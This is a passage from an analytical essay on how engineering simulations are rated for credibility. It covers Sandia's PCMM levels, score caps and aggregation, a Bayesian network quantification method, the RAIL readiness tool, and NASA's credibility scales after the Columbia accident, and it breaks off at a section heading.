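The PCMM's levels for solution verification depend on how many outputs the team has examined in this way. At level 2 the error estimates are small for some outputs under some conditions. At level 3 they are small for all important outputs over the whole range of the application. Roy describes a simulation of heating on a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound that shows why the range matters. The estimated error on the finest of three grids was about 0.5%, and the results converged at the expected rate almost everywhere along the surface, except where the flow turned turbulent and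 the heating rose sharply. A designer who needed to know the heating there could not rely on the convergence elsewhere.

At level 1, the table requires a qualitative estimate of numerical effects, while the accompanying text requires "some kind of formal method", such as a study of how sensitive an output is to the mesh. An analyst who has only looked at two plots could claim level 1 under the table but probably not under the text. The Sandia cone study, whose finer run never finished, is closer to level 1 than to level 2 under either version.

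To catch human error, the analysts check their own inputs and outputs at level 1, and someone with a degree of independence checks them at level 2. At level 3, independent practitioners reproduce the important simulations with the same software. This should expose a wrong material property or a misread plot, but not a bug in the software, which would affect both teams' results. The check therefore can't make up for weak code verification.

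### Comparison with experiments

Oberkampf and colleagues assess model validation by precision and completeness. Precision is how well the experimenters know their measurement errors and the conditions that the simulation needs as inputs. Completeness is how closely the experimental hardware and conditions resemble the application. Unlike solution verification, model validation does not require small errors at any level.

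At level 1 a team has some numerical comparisons between simulation and measurement, but the outputs or conditions are not directly relevant, or the experimental errors are unknown. If a thermocouple might be wrong by 40 °C, a 20 °C difference is little evidence about the model's accuracy. Level 2 requires comparisons for some key outputs in separate effects tests and a limited number of integral effects tests. The uncertainties must be well known for most of the separate effects tests, but need not be for the integral ones. Unknowns like the paint's emissivity in the Sandia cone study keep an integral test at this level. Level 3 requires many tests of both kinds, and the integral tests must be very similar to the application in hardware, conditions and interacting physics.

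Pilch arranges such tests in a pyramid, aiming for what he calls the "right answer for the right reason". For a structure with bolted joints, experimenters first measure the properties of a joint, then test a single joint, then a structure with several, then a mock-up that adds an object embedded in foam, and finally the full system. The tests become more complex and fewer toward the top.

From level 1 upward the comparison has to be quantitative, though the PCMM does not prescribe a formula. Oberkampf (2007) proposes one in *Predictive Capability in Computational Science and Engineering*. He plots the range of values from the simulation and the range from repeated experiments as cumulative curves, which show the share of results below each temperature, and takes the area between them. If every measurement were 24 °C above its counterpart in the simulation, the area would be 24 °C. Because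 the area is in physical units, it is easy to compare with a safety margin. It also reflects differences in spread that a comparison of averages would miss.

### Tuning on parts or on the whole

Suppose two models agree equally well with an integral test, but one was tuned to separate-effects tests and the other to integral tests. Oberkampf and colleagues hold that the first has more predictive capability. They give little argument for this, but a small example shows why.

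Suppose an object in a test fire receives 60 kilowatts per square metre, 40 from radiation and 20 from convection, but the experiment measures only the total. A team that tunes its model to this total might choose 50 and 10 and still match the test perfectly. If the accident happens in a stronger wind that doubles the convection, the object receives 40 + 40 = 80, but the tuned model predicts 50 + 20 = 70. A second team measures convection separately in a wind tunnel, gets 20, and computes the radiation from its physics. If its total also comes to 60, its model matches the test without having been tuned to it, and predicts 80 for the accident.

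Only the second team can still use the integral test as a check, because the first team tuned its model to that test. If the second team's total had come out at 45, the team would have known from the mismatch that something was missing. The first team would have turned up a parameter until the gap closed. Pilch describes this practice in a blast calculation. Analysts ran a blast test, adjusted the overall stiffness and damping of their model until it fitted, and then used it to predict other environments. He calls such parameters knobs that stand in for missing or unknown physics. In the improved version, the team validates its models of joints and foam on separate tests and keeps the blast test as a check.

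This argument assumes that the two models fit the integral test equally well, but a model tuned to that test will usually fit it better. A manager may then have to choose between a tuned model with a small error and an untuned one with a larger error, and the PCMM's comparison does not settle that choice. For conditions close to the test, the tuned model may well be more accurate. Oberkampf himself claims that keeping calibration and validation apart is more reliable when the prediction is far from the tested conditions and when nobody can test the complete system. Both are true of nuclear weapons in accidents. A property measured on its own may also change inside the system, for instance when hot foam is squeezed between metal parts, so separate tests can't replace integral ones.

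Oberkampf contrasts his approach with the Bayesian one, in which analysts start with a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter and update it with experimental data. He objects that this tunes the parameters as if the model were correct. That is a fair criticism of some Bayesian work, but Liu and colleagues' Bayesian analysis of the thermal challenge problem explicitly estimated the model's bias.

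The same reasoning explains a requirement that appears in the text for level 3 validation but not in the table. Some predictions of separate effects tests, and most predictions of integral effects tests, should be "blind", meaning that analysts compute the result before they see the measurements. Analysts who know the answer can tune a model without meaning to. They can choose whichever of two turbulence formulations fits better, stop refining the mesh once the curves agree, or look for input errors only when the result is off. Each choice may be defensible, but together they make the agreement weaker evidence for the model.

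Blind prediction matters more for integral tests than for separate effects tests. Integral tests involve more adjustable choices, which give an analyst more ways to reach agreement, and there are fewer of them, so each one counts for more. Separate effects tests often supply the values for the model's parameters, and a team can't make a blind prediction of data it has already used. A team that went only by the table could claim level 3 without any blind predictions, omitting one of the stronger pieces of evidence called for in the PCMM.

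### Tracing the uncertainties

At level 0 of the last element, the team runs the model with one value for each input, perhaps with a few informal "what if" cases. At level 1, it gives the inputs ranges or probability distributions and computes the effect on the output, but makes many strong assumptions, such as that every quantity follows a bell curve or that all of them vary independently. Assuming independence can be dangerous. For example, wind may raise both the burning rate and the convection, and an analysis that treats these as unrelated will underestimate how often the hottest combinations occur.

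The main change at level 2 is that the team keeps aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate all the way to the output. Suppose the insulation varies from batch to batch, and nobody knows the convection coefficient. With the lowest plausible coefficient, 0.1% of weapons would overheat, and with the highest, 8% would. If the team treated the coefficient as if it also varied at random, it might report a single figure of 2%. At level 2 it reports the full range instead, so the decision maker can see that the width of the range comes from ignorance about one number, and that an experiment could narrow it.

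Sensitivity analysis helps choose that experiment. Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish the inputs that affect the output most from those that contribute most to its uncertainty. The two lists can differ because an input may have a strong effect but be known so precisely that it adds almost no uncertainty. Designers can use the first list to improve the system and the second to see where more testing or tighter manufacturing would help. At level 2, a team measures these effects for most parameters. At level 3, it also covers the form of the model, for example by running competing models of the same process, such as the two turbulence formulations in the Sandia cone study.

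Calculating uncertainty introduces numerical errors of its own. If the true chance of failure is 1%, a team that does 100 random runs expects one failure but could easily see none or two. Pilch illustrates this with two analyses that differ only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sampling. Level 2 requires an estimate of these errors, and level 3 requires them to be small.

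Level 3 also requires a detailed look at the uncertainty that extrapolation adds. Oberkampf shows one way to do this for a surface temperature. The area between the curves from the validation experiments was 24 °C, and he applied it to the untested conditions as an epistemic uncertainty of ±24 °C. This is much better than leaving the model's known error out of the prediction, but someone must still argue that the error will not be larger in the accident than in the tests.

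### Who reviews the work

Every element has the same requirement for peer review, but Oberkampf and colleagues describe it differently in different parts of their report.

| Part of the 2007 report | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | Some assessment by an internal group | Some assessments by an external group | Essentially all assessments by an independent, external group |
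| Section 3.5, on the levels in general | Some assessment by an internal group | Some assessments by an internal group | Essentially all assessments by independent groups |
| Main table | None listed | Some peer review | Independent peer review |
| Section 4.2, on each element | None listed | Some review, such as an informal or internal one | Independent review, such as a formal one by the customer or by outsiders |

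The conflict at level 2 affects scores. Suppose a team estimates its numerical errors carefully, has someone check the inputs, and asks two in-house colleagues to review the work. The team earns level 2 for solution verification under section 4.2, but not under the executive summary, because nobody from outside took part. At level 1, a team with no review qualifies under the table but not under the executive summary or section 3.5.

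Section 4.2 is probably the best guide to the intended meaning, since it repeats the same wording for all six elements and fits the table. Assessors work from the table and the detailed text, while a busy decision maker is more likely to read the executive summary. That reader would take a score of 2 to mean that outsiders had examined the work, but the assessor may have given it for an informal discussion among colleagues.

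At Level 3, a formal review by the customer counts as independent. The customer has a strong reason to find mistakes in a simulation it will depend on. But a customer who needs the component approved by a certain date also has a reason not to look too closely, and may not have anyone who can judge a convergence study. A sensible assessor would record next to each score who reviewed the work and whether they belonged to the team, the laboratory, the customer or none of these.

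## How the scores are assigned, compared with requirements and combined

The levels in the Sandia table are cumulative. Teams in trial assessments had often met only some of the descriptions for the next level up, so Oberkampf and colleagues allow scores in tenths. A team that has met half of the descriptions for level 2 can score 1.5.

The instructions don't explain how to weigh one requirement against another. Level 2 of solution verification requires an estimate of the numerical error, an independent check of inputs and outputs, and some peer review. A team with only the check and the review has met two of the three requirements and might claim 1.7. Another assessor could reasonably give it 1.2, because estimating the numerical error is the main purpose of the element. From either score, a reader can learn only that the team is partway to level 2.

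Oberkampf and colleagues want people with detailed knowledge of an element to score it, but such people often work on the project and would like it to look good. The instructions are to score the actual state of the work, not what is nearly achieved or what would impress a program review. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) reviewed the PCMM and four other approaches to simulation credibility in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* and criticized all five for relying on self-reported information with few ways to check it, a serious weakness when an outside supplier delivers the model.

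### The cap on validation and uncertainty scores

Assessors have to score code verification and solution verification first, because the lower of these two scores limits two others. Neither model validation nor uncertainty quantification may score higher than

min(code verification, solution verification) + 2.

A comparison with experiments assumes that the program is correct, the analysts made no mistakes and the numerical error is small. Oberkampf and colleagues had found that these assumptions were often unfounded.

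Since the scale stops at 3, the cap has an effect only when the lower of the two verification scores is below 1. If that score is 0, the other two elements can score at most 2, and if it is 0.5, they can score at most 2.5.

This penalty is mild, because a team that has never examined its numerical error can still get a 2 for validation, in a column headed "High-Consequence". A limit of one level above the lower verification score would fit the stated reason better, since it would take effect whenever that score was below 2. But the table already shows the verification scores, and a tighter cap would hide differences in the quality of the experiments, because two teams with no error estimate would both get at most 1 for validation even if one had far better tests. The case for a tighter cap is strongest when a decision maker is likely to look only at the validation score.

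### Assessed and required levels

After the assessment, the project team rereads the same descriptions as possible requirements and chooses a required level for each element. Oberkampf and colleagues give an example with assessed scores of [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] and required scores of [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. Colors show how each element compares with its requirement. Green means the element meets it, yellow that it falls short by up to one level, pink by more than one and up to two, and red by more than two.

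| Element | Assessed | Required | Shortfall | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 2 | 2 | 0 | Green |
| Code verification | 1 | 1 | 0 | Green |
| Solution verification | 0 | 2 | 2 | Pink |
| Model validation | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yellow |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 0 | 3 | 3 | Red |

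In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, Swiler and Knupp say this comparison is meant to help a project decide which work to do first and where to put its resources. Here, uncertainty quantification is the only red element, but the team can't raise it to the required 3 until it has raised solution verification from 0 to at least 1. Until then, the cap holds uncertainty quantification to 2.

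The colours are calculated by subtracting one level from another, but the distance between levels is undefined, so the colours are a poor guide to how much work is left. Validation is one level short and solution verification is two, yet a new series of fire tests for validation could easily cost more than a finer-mesh study for solution verification. Oberkampf and colleagues note that time and cost rise significantly at the higher levels.

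The choice of required levels can also be misused. A manager who has already seen a score of 1 for geometry may be tempted to decide that 1 is enough. Writing down the required levels before the assessment, without showing them to the assessors, would prevent this and keep the scores independent of the requirements.

In *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) mention a seemingly unwritten rule at Sandia that any analysis for the nuclear weapons program should reach level 2. They call the rule incorrect because analyses with lower scores often gave decision makers very useful information. In their revision, they make clear that a team may choose a different level for each element.

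Oberkampf and colleagues found it useful to ask what maturity level a project needs, although the question was difficult to answer. Asking it got the people who run the simulations to talk to the people who would use the results, which mattered most when those users were not paying for the work.

### A higher score for the same prediction

A rising PCMM score does not mean that the predictions have become more accurate, although users commonly took it that way. Oberkampf and colleagues show this with an example based on the scores above. The team has been simulating a component with welded joints, using a single value for weld strength. It repeats the simulation with a range of values and finds that the variation between welds has a large effect on the result. The score for uncertainty quantification rises from 0 to 1, and the full set becomes [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1].

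The model and its agreement with experiments have not changed, so the predictions are as accurate as before. The score rose because the new runs showed the decision maker how uncertain the predictions are. Suppose the single run had put the breaking load at 50 kilonewtons, and the new runs put it anywhere between 35 and 60. If the component has to carry 40, the design looked safe before and now looks doubtful.

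### Averages and weakest links

A manager responsible for several subsystems, each with six scores, will often want a single number. Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against this. The levels within an element are ordered, but the six elements are not. They argue that averaging the scores is like calculating the breaking strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. In the example with required levels, the average assessed score is about 0.8, which doesn't show that the team has made no formal attempt to assess its numerical error.

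They also expect managers to insist on combining the scores, so they offer a fallback that reports the minimum, mean and maximum together. Their example has four subsystems.

| Element | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 | Subsystem 4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
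| Code verification | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution verification | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model validation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The 24 scores add up to 25.5, so the mean is 25.5/24 = 1.0625, and the triple is [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The manager can tell from the 0.0 that something is badly undeveloped, but not what it is or how often it occurs. Three of the scores are 0, so the minimum would stay the same even if the teams raised two of them.

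The column of lowest scores, which is not part of the Sandia method, would be a better summary. It takes six numbers instead of three, but it shows that the weak points are the two kinds of verification and the treatment of uncertainty. It also avoids an inconsistency in the triple, which includes a minimum taken across six elements that Oberkampf and colleagues call "apples and oranges". If they are right, a 1 for code verification can't be compared with a 1 for validation because the scores have no common unit, and a minimum across elements is as hard to interpret as a mean. The general definitions of the levels, which run from personal judgment to formal assessment, do give the overall minimum some meaning, but a minimum within one element doesn't depend on them.

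Hills and colleagues also reject summary indexes, arguing that they lose too much information and suggest a precision that is likely to mislead. They point out that the problem arises even within a single element, because a model may handle heat conduction well and foam decomposition badly, yet the assessor must give its physics one score.

Even the minimum score can overrate a whole system. Barbedienne and colleagues explain that errors acceptable in each part may add up to an unacceptable error in the assembly. For example, if four linked models are each allowed an error of 20 °C and all err in the same direction, the final temperature could be off by 80 °C. None of the five approaches they reviewed deals with this systematically. They suggest measuring how much each part affects the output that the decision depends on. Standard sensitivity analysis only partly helps, because it measures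 the influence of individual parameters, and there is no obvious way to combine these into a total for a model with one influential parameter and 20 irrelevant ones.

### Turning levels into a probability

Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, tried to produce a single number for the degree of belief that a simulation is adequate for a given use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims in which conditional probabilities link each claim to the ones it depends on. Their network starts with three yes-or-no grades for an experiment: whether it involves the same physics as the real system, whether its results carry over to the real system's scale, and whether its measurement errors are acceptable.

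The example used to illustrate the grades is water flowing through a straight channel at a Reynolds number of 5,000. The Reynolds number indicates whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. An experiment in a curved pipe fails on relevance, and one in a straight pipe that covers only Reynolds numbers from 10 to 1,000 fails on scale.

The network turns the grades into a belief that the data apply to the real system. This belief is 0 if the experiment is irrelevant and 1 if it passes all three tests. A relevant experiment gets 0.6 if only its measurements fail, 0.2 if only its scale fails, and 0.05 if both do. The network then combines applicability with accuracy. Belief that the simulation is adequate is 1 if the data apply and the simulation matches them, 0.3 if they apply and it doesn't match, and 0.25 if it matches data that don't apply. So if a simulation matches a relevant, well-measured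 experiment at the wrong scale, the belief is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40.

The test case was a flood at a nuclear power plant that damages a building and disables its diesel generators. The simulation code, Neutrino, represents water as many moving particles. Lin and Dinh had two sets of experiments. In a dam-break test, released water hit a fixed object, and the code predicted the peak pressure with an error of 3.6%. In the other test, solid blocks fell or floated in water, and the errors were 5.5% and 4.4%. All three errors were well below the 20% limit, but the second experiment was too small to represent the flood. The network gave a belief of 100% from the dam break alone and 36% from the moving blocks alone.

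To combine the scores, Lin and Dinh weighted each experiment by its importance, its measurement quality and its similarity to the real flood. The dam break scored 1 and got a weight of 0.73, while the moving blocks scored 0.36 and got a weight of 0.27. The combined score is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.36, or 83%.

The distances between levels are undefined, so this calculation depends on several choices by Lin and Dinh. They say they assigned the conditional probabilities arbitrarily to express the relative importance of different failures. They also convert measurement-quality levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so each level counts ten times as much as the one below. They give no evidence for that ratio.

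The published weights also contain a mistake. The case study assigns 0.1 to the dam break, at level 1, and 0.01 to the moving blocks, at level 2, which reverses the scale. The listed inputs also don't reproduce the published weights. With those inputs, the stated formula gives weights of 0.85 and 0.15 and a belief of about 91%. Correcting the two reversed values lowers the belief to about 86%. The differences from the reported 83% are modest.

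Lin and Dinh tested how much such choices matter. When they varied the weight of the dam break from 0.44 to 1, the belief ranged from 64% to 100%. When they treated the question of scale as undecided, the belief fell to 71%. The method's main advantage over an informal verdict is that a critic can see each number, change it and recalculate.

The next step, which converts the belief into a monetary loss, is weaker. Lin and Dinh assumed that an adequate simulation could be wrong by at most 20% and an inadequate one by at most 100%, then combined the two cases according to the belief. They applied the result to 60 cycles of a wave hitting the building, with invented losses of $10 for light damage, $50 for moderate and $100 for severe.

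| Belief that the simulation is adequate | Light | Moderate | Severe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 39 | 0 | $36 |
| 83% | 0 | 60 | 0 | $50 |
| 50% | 0 | 34 | 26 | $71.67 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 | $100 |

They used 50% to represent an informal assessment, because the two experiments had seemed to contradict each other, and concluded that their method reduced the expected loss by 30%. But the flood does the same damage whatever anyone believes about the simulation. By this measure, an analyst could reduce the expected loss even further, to $36, just by declaring the simulation perfect.

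The blending also hides the worst case. At 83%, the table shows no severe damage, but the method still leaves a 17% chance that the simulation is inadequate. In that case, the assumed 100% error would make all 60 cycles severe. Oberkampf and colleagues found the same fault in averaging the strengths of a chain's links.

The network also leaves out much of what the PCMM rates. Lin and Dinh assumed that the code had already passed verification, so their 83% is conditional on verification, which the PCMM scores separately.

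Lane, Gorman and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, examined the feasibility of this type of method for GOTHIC, a code that the nuclear industry already uses. They chose a separate effects test and a more complex integral effects test for which GOTHIC's accuracy was already known, so they could check the method's answer. They see the greatest need for such methods in new reactor designs, where engineers lack the experience to judge a simulation informally. But this type of method also needs experts to set its probabilities, and they would lack that experience too.

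### Taking the minimum

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, adapted NASA's nine technology readiness levels to AI and built a program that assigns a project a level from a written description, without using averages. Level 3 means that the method has worked on benchmarks, level 5 that it has worked on real data from the intended use, and level 7 that a prototype is running where people will use it.

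RAIL divides the judgement among several instances of a language model. One looks for the most realistic setting in which the system has demonstrably worked and proposes a level from 1 to 9. Six others each examine one possible weakness: the specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. Each of the six returns a cap of 9, 6 or 4, where 9 means no restriction, and must quote the passage that justifies any lower cap. An ordinary program then takes the minimum of the proposed level and the six caps. If the project is in a regulated field and the description mentions no certification, the result can't exceed 7. A final instance of the language model reviews everything and may lower the result but not raise it.

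Vasquez and colleagues introduced this division because impressive results tended to outweigh a stated defect when a single model was used. With a fixed minimum, a project with unresolved legal problems over its data stays at 4 no matter how well it performs.

Taking the minimum of scores on different scales requires ranking their levels in a common order, though not knowing the distances between them. Someone had to decide that a serious gap in data quality is equivalent to level 4 on a scale that measures where a system has worked. Different caps would give different results from the same evidence, and the test of RAIL could not show which caps are right. Vasquez and colleagues tested it on ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution, with one language model and no expert ratings to compare against, so they claim to have shown how the method behaves, not that it is accurate.

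RAIL's levels ranged from 3 to 5, which is plausible for student research. A single model using the same nine-level scale gave eight theses the same level as RAIL and the other two a level one higher. The single model gave one of those two, a thesis on detecting tomatoes, a 5. RAIL capped it at 4 because its data-quality check found an acknowledgement in the thesis that the classes in the real validation set were unbalanced. RAIL took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single model.

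An earlier AI version of the readiness levels, also applied by a single model, gave an average score of 6.2, compared with RAIL's 4.5. Vasquez and colleagues say that this gap of 1.7 levels measures the inflation in the earlier version, but that assumes the levels are equally spaced. The individual scores support the claim of inflation without that assumption, since the earlier version rated eight of the ten theses higher than RAIL did and the other two the same.

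RAIL and the PCMM differ most in how they treat missing evidence. In the PCMM, a team that has not looked at its numerical error scores 0 for solution verification. RAIL doesn't cap a score for a possible weakness if the description doesn't mention it or the language model's answer about it is unreadable. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule because the program is given only a short description, and a single model had tended to invent gaps when the text didn't mention something. The tomato thesis lost a level because its author reported a problem, and it would have kept its 5 if the author had left the sentence out. Such a rule may be acceptable for sorting a large number of project summaries, but in a safety review it would reward teams for not looking for problems.

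## NASA's credibility scales, 2006 to 2024

Like Sandia's model, NASA's 2008 credibility scale and its successors give missing evidence a score of 0. The agency began work on a standard for simulations after the space shuttle Columbia accident, in which managers never learned how far engineers had extrapolated a model. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off and hit the left wing. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, describes how engineers then estimated the damage with a program called Crater.

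Crater dated from the Apollo program, when engineers used it to estimate damage from micrometeoroids. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Within its tested range it was conservative, predicting deeper damage than occurred. Outside that range nobody knew how precise it was, and the foam was an estimated 400 times larger than the range allowed. The engineer who ran the program had formal training but had used it only twice before.

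Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile. Engineers discounted the prediction because the program had overpredicted damage in tests with small projectiles and ignored the tile's denser lower layer. They assumed that the foam had not reached the shuttle's skin, and never presented all their assumptions to the mission managers.

Columbia broke apart during re-entry and all seven astronauts died. The fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which has carbon panels instead of tiles, and the engineers had assessed that area mainly by judgment. More careful use of Crater would therefore probably not have saved the crew, but the investigators still criticized how the engineers had used it.

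### From the accident to the interim standard

In January 2004 a NASA team published *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*, which identified the investigators' findings that applied to the whole agency. Its fourth action called for a standard for developing, documenting and operating models and simulations. The action's six objectives included user interfaces that block out-of-range inputs and a procedure for reporting results that look unrealistic, but none mentioned a credibility scale. The Chief Engineer, Christopher Scolese, added the requirement for a scale in 2006, according to Babula, Bertch and colleagues in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, a companion paper with the same main title.

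By then another panel had criticized the models NASA was using to return the shuttle to flight. It reported in July 2005 that the agency had spent tens of millions of dollars on them without a formal development plan or thorough outside review. Nobody had analysed how sensitive the models were to their inputs, and the uncertainty in each model fed into the next.

The goal of NASA's interim standard (NASA, 2006) was to properly convey the credibility of simulation results to people making critical decisions. The document contained two rival scales. One, from NASA's Langley Research Center, had seven categories: code verification, solution verification, validation, prediction uncertainty, technical review, process control and the analyst's qualifications. In a later, refined version, Blattnig and colleagues kept the number of categories small because psychologists had found that people can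 handle only five to nine distinct judgments at a time. They used four levels so that assessors would not be tempted to settle on a middle one, as they would with an odd number.

A researcher tried the refined scale on a statistical study of hurricane records going back to 1851. Validation scored only 1 because the study treated the records as error-free and the scale gave no partial credit for the rest of the validation work, which the researcher thought deserved a 4. The researcher estimated that meeting level 3 throughout would have added about 25% to the work, with a range from 1% to 100%. Some of that effort, such as formal software quality assurance, would have added little value.

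### The 2008 Credibility Assessment Scale

The permanent standard of July 2008 replaced both scales with the Credibility Assessment Scale. It has eight factors, each rated from 0 to 4, where 0 always means insufficient evidence.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Conceptual and mathematical models checked | Key features pass unit and regression tests | Formal estimate of numerical error | Numerical error small for all important features |
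| Validation | Agrees with simple textbook cases | Agrees with experiments or other simulations on single phenomena | Agrees with experiments on something close to the real system | Agrees with the real system in its real environment |
| Input pedigree | Traceable to informal documents | Traceable to formal documents | Agrees with experiments on something close to the real system | Agrees with real-world data |
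| Results uncertainty | Qualitative estimate | Deterministic analysis or expert opinion | Non-deterministic analysis | Non-deterministic analysis plus numerical error |
| Results robustness | Qualitative estimate | Sensitivity known for a few parameters | Known for many | Known for most, including the key ones |
| Use history | Passes simple tests | Used before for critical decisions | Missions confirmed earlier predictions | De facto standard |
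| Management | Managed process | Established process | Predictable process | Continual improvement |
| People's qualifications | Engineering or science degree | Formal training and experience | Advanced degree or extensive experience | Extensive experience with this particular model |

The score for each of the first five factors is a weighted average of the evidence and the peer review it has passed, with the review weighted at most 0.3. The overall score is the lowest of the eight factor scores. Early drafts used a weighted average for the overall score as well, until senior managers changed it during the final review.

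A decision maker receives the best estimate of the result, a statement of its uncertainty, the scores, and any caveats, such as a broken assumption in the model.

Babula and colleagues tried the scale on a model of the James Webb Space Telescope. The model predicts how the telescope's structure vibrates, which affects how sharp its images are. They scored it in 2008 as it should stand just before launch, assuming that all planned tests and reviews went well. The model ran on NASTRAN, a commercial program. The team had not asked the vendor for evidence of unit and regression tests, and thought a vendor might refuse to hand it over. The evidence for verification therefore stayed at level 1. Peer review earned a 2, which gave

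0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.

The other seven scores ranged from 2.3 to 4.0, and the average was 2.9, but the overall score was 1.3. In the same assessment, NASTRAN received a 4 for use history because the aerospace industry relies on it widely. Babula and colleagues called this a catch-22 and wanted a later revision to resolve it. The 1.3 alone does not show whether the code was faulty or the vendor's records were missing.

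The weights cause a different problem because they treat the levels as evenly spaced. With a review weight of 0.3, a factor with no evidence and a perfect review scores 1.2, while one with level 1 evidence and no review scores 0.7. The score also depends heavily on who employs the reviewers. In the Webb example, a team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center independently reproduced the contractor's results, but this counted as internal review because Goddard runs the project. If another NASA centre had done the same work, the review would have earned a 4 and the verification score would have risen to 1.9. Independence deserves some credit, but two levels is a lot for identical work.

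### Resistance inside NASA

When NASA asked its ten centres in 2008 whether they agreed with the proposed standard, five did and five did not (Zang, 2010, *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*). The main objections were that the scope was unclear, the documentation was burdensome, NASA should issue guidance instead of requirements, and the standard should not include a scale. NASA added a matrix to clarify the scope, but the Chief Engineer insisted on the scale. The agency issued the standard without making it mandatory.

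Compliance probably cost less than the objectors feared. According to Zang, Lockheed Martin, which was building the Orion spacecraft, estimated that it would add 1% to its simulation costs. *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, by Zang, Barth and colleagues, gives the estimate as a few percent. On Ares I-X, a test rocket, one engineer needed about a day to read the standard, do the assessments and prepare a 20-slide briefing. But Lockheed Martin already had well-documented processes, and a less organised team would have more to write down.

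NASA's centres willingly imposed the standard on contractors but were reluctant to apply it to their own work. Zang and colleagues found that some engineers felt the scale challenged their technical credibility. The factor for people's qualifications met the strongest resistance, although it also strongly influenced decision makers.

In its 2016 revision, NASA dropped that factor and added one for the pedigree of the data used to build the model. It also replaced use history with a factor for how much the model and its use had changed since earlier successes. Level 4 now required both to be nearly identical to those in an earlier success, so a popular program no longer earned a 4 just for being the industry's usual choice.

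### When the standard applies

The matrix added in 2008 compares the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision. In 2016 NASA expanded it from four consequence levels to five, and the 2024 standard has the same colour pattern. Medical regulators also base their requirements on these two factors.

| Model's influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
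|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model in a red box is a clear candidate for the whole standard. For a model in a yellow box, the project's managers decide whether to apply the standard together with NASA's technical authority, an engineer independent of the project's budget. There is no pressing reason to apply the standard to a model in a green box. Catastrophic consequences include death, permanent disability, the loss of a vehicle and a missed launch window.

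Influence depends on what other evidence the decision maker has. A model has controlling influence if nobody has data from the real system in its real environment, data from a similar system in a similar environment, or results from another model. A team also needs such data to get a high validation score. The models that most need the standard therefore often can't score well on validation, and a low score may reflect the lack of data more than the team's effort.

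The project chooses its own thresholds, considering how critical the decision is, and reports the gap between each threshold and the level it achieved. The matrix itself doesn't set any required scores.

### Two assessments instead of one

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) splits the old scale in two, because some teams only build a model and others only use one. The capability assessment covers the model as its developers release it, and the results assessment covers a particular use of it. The table shortens the level definitions, leaves out level 0, and combines factors that have nearly the same definitions in both assessments.

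| Factor | Assessment | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree of data or inputs | Both | Some traceable to informal documents | Most traceable to formal documents; uncertainties estimated | All traceable to a representative source; significant data acceptable | All traceable to the real system and acceptable |
| Verification | Capability | Informal, with some evidence | Documented; most important errors meet requirements | Rigorous; all important errors meet requirements | Reliable; all errors meet requirements |
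| Validation | Capability | Conceptual model suits the problem | Compares well with a representative system for some important outputs | Compares well with the real system in a representative environment for all important outputs | Compares well with the real system in its own environment for all outputs, over the full range |
| Use | Results | Suitable type of model and acceptable assumptions, but a substantially new use | Within the model's limits; moderate differences from earlier uses | Within the verified range; minor differences | Within the validated range; nearly identical to earlier uses |
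| Uncertainty | Results | Sources identified and described in words | Most sources quantified and classified | All known sources carried through to most outputs | Statistical analysis of all outputs |
| Robustness | Results | Sensitivity judged by analogy | Known for a few parameters | Known for many | Known for most, and for many combinations |
| Technical review | Both | Informal and internal | Formal and internal | Independent | Independent, and reviewers reproduce the outcomes |
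| Process management | Both | Informally documented | Formally documented | Controlled, with compliance measured | Measurements used for improvement |

Some of these definitions are easier to apply than Sandia's. Under robustness, for example, "few" means less than 20% of the parameters, "many" means 20% to 50%, and "most" means more than half. Others remain vague. Verification requires "rigorous" practices at level 3 and "reliable" ones at level 4, and two assessors could easily disagree about the difference.

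NASA also abandoned the overall score. The factors are largely independent, so in the 2024 text NASA advises against comparing or combining them, much as Sandia had in 2007. NASA gives no partial credit, while Sandia allowed tenths of a level.

### A good model outside its tested range

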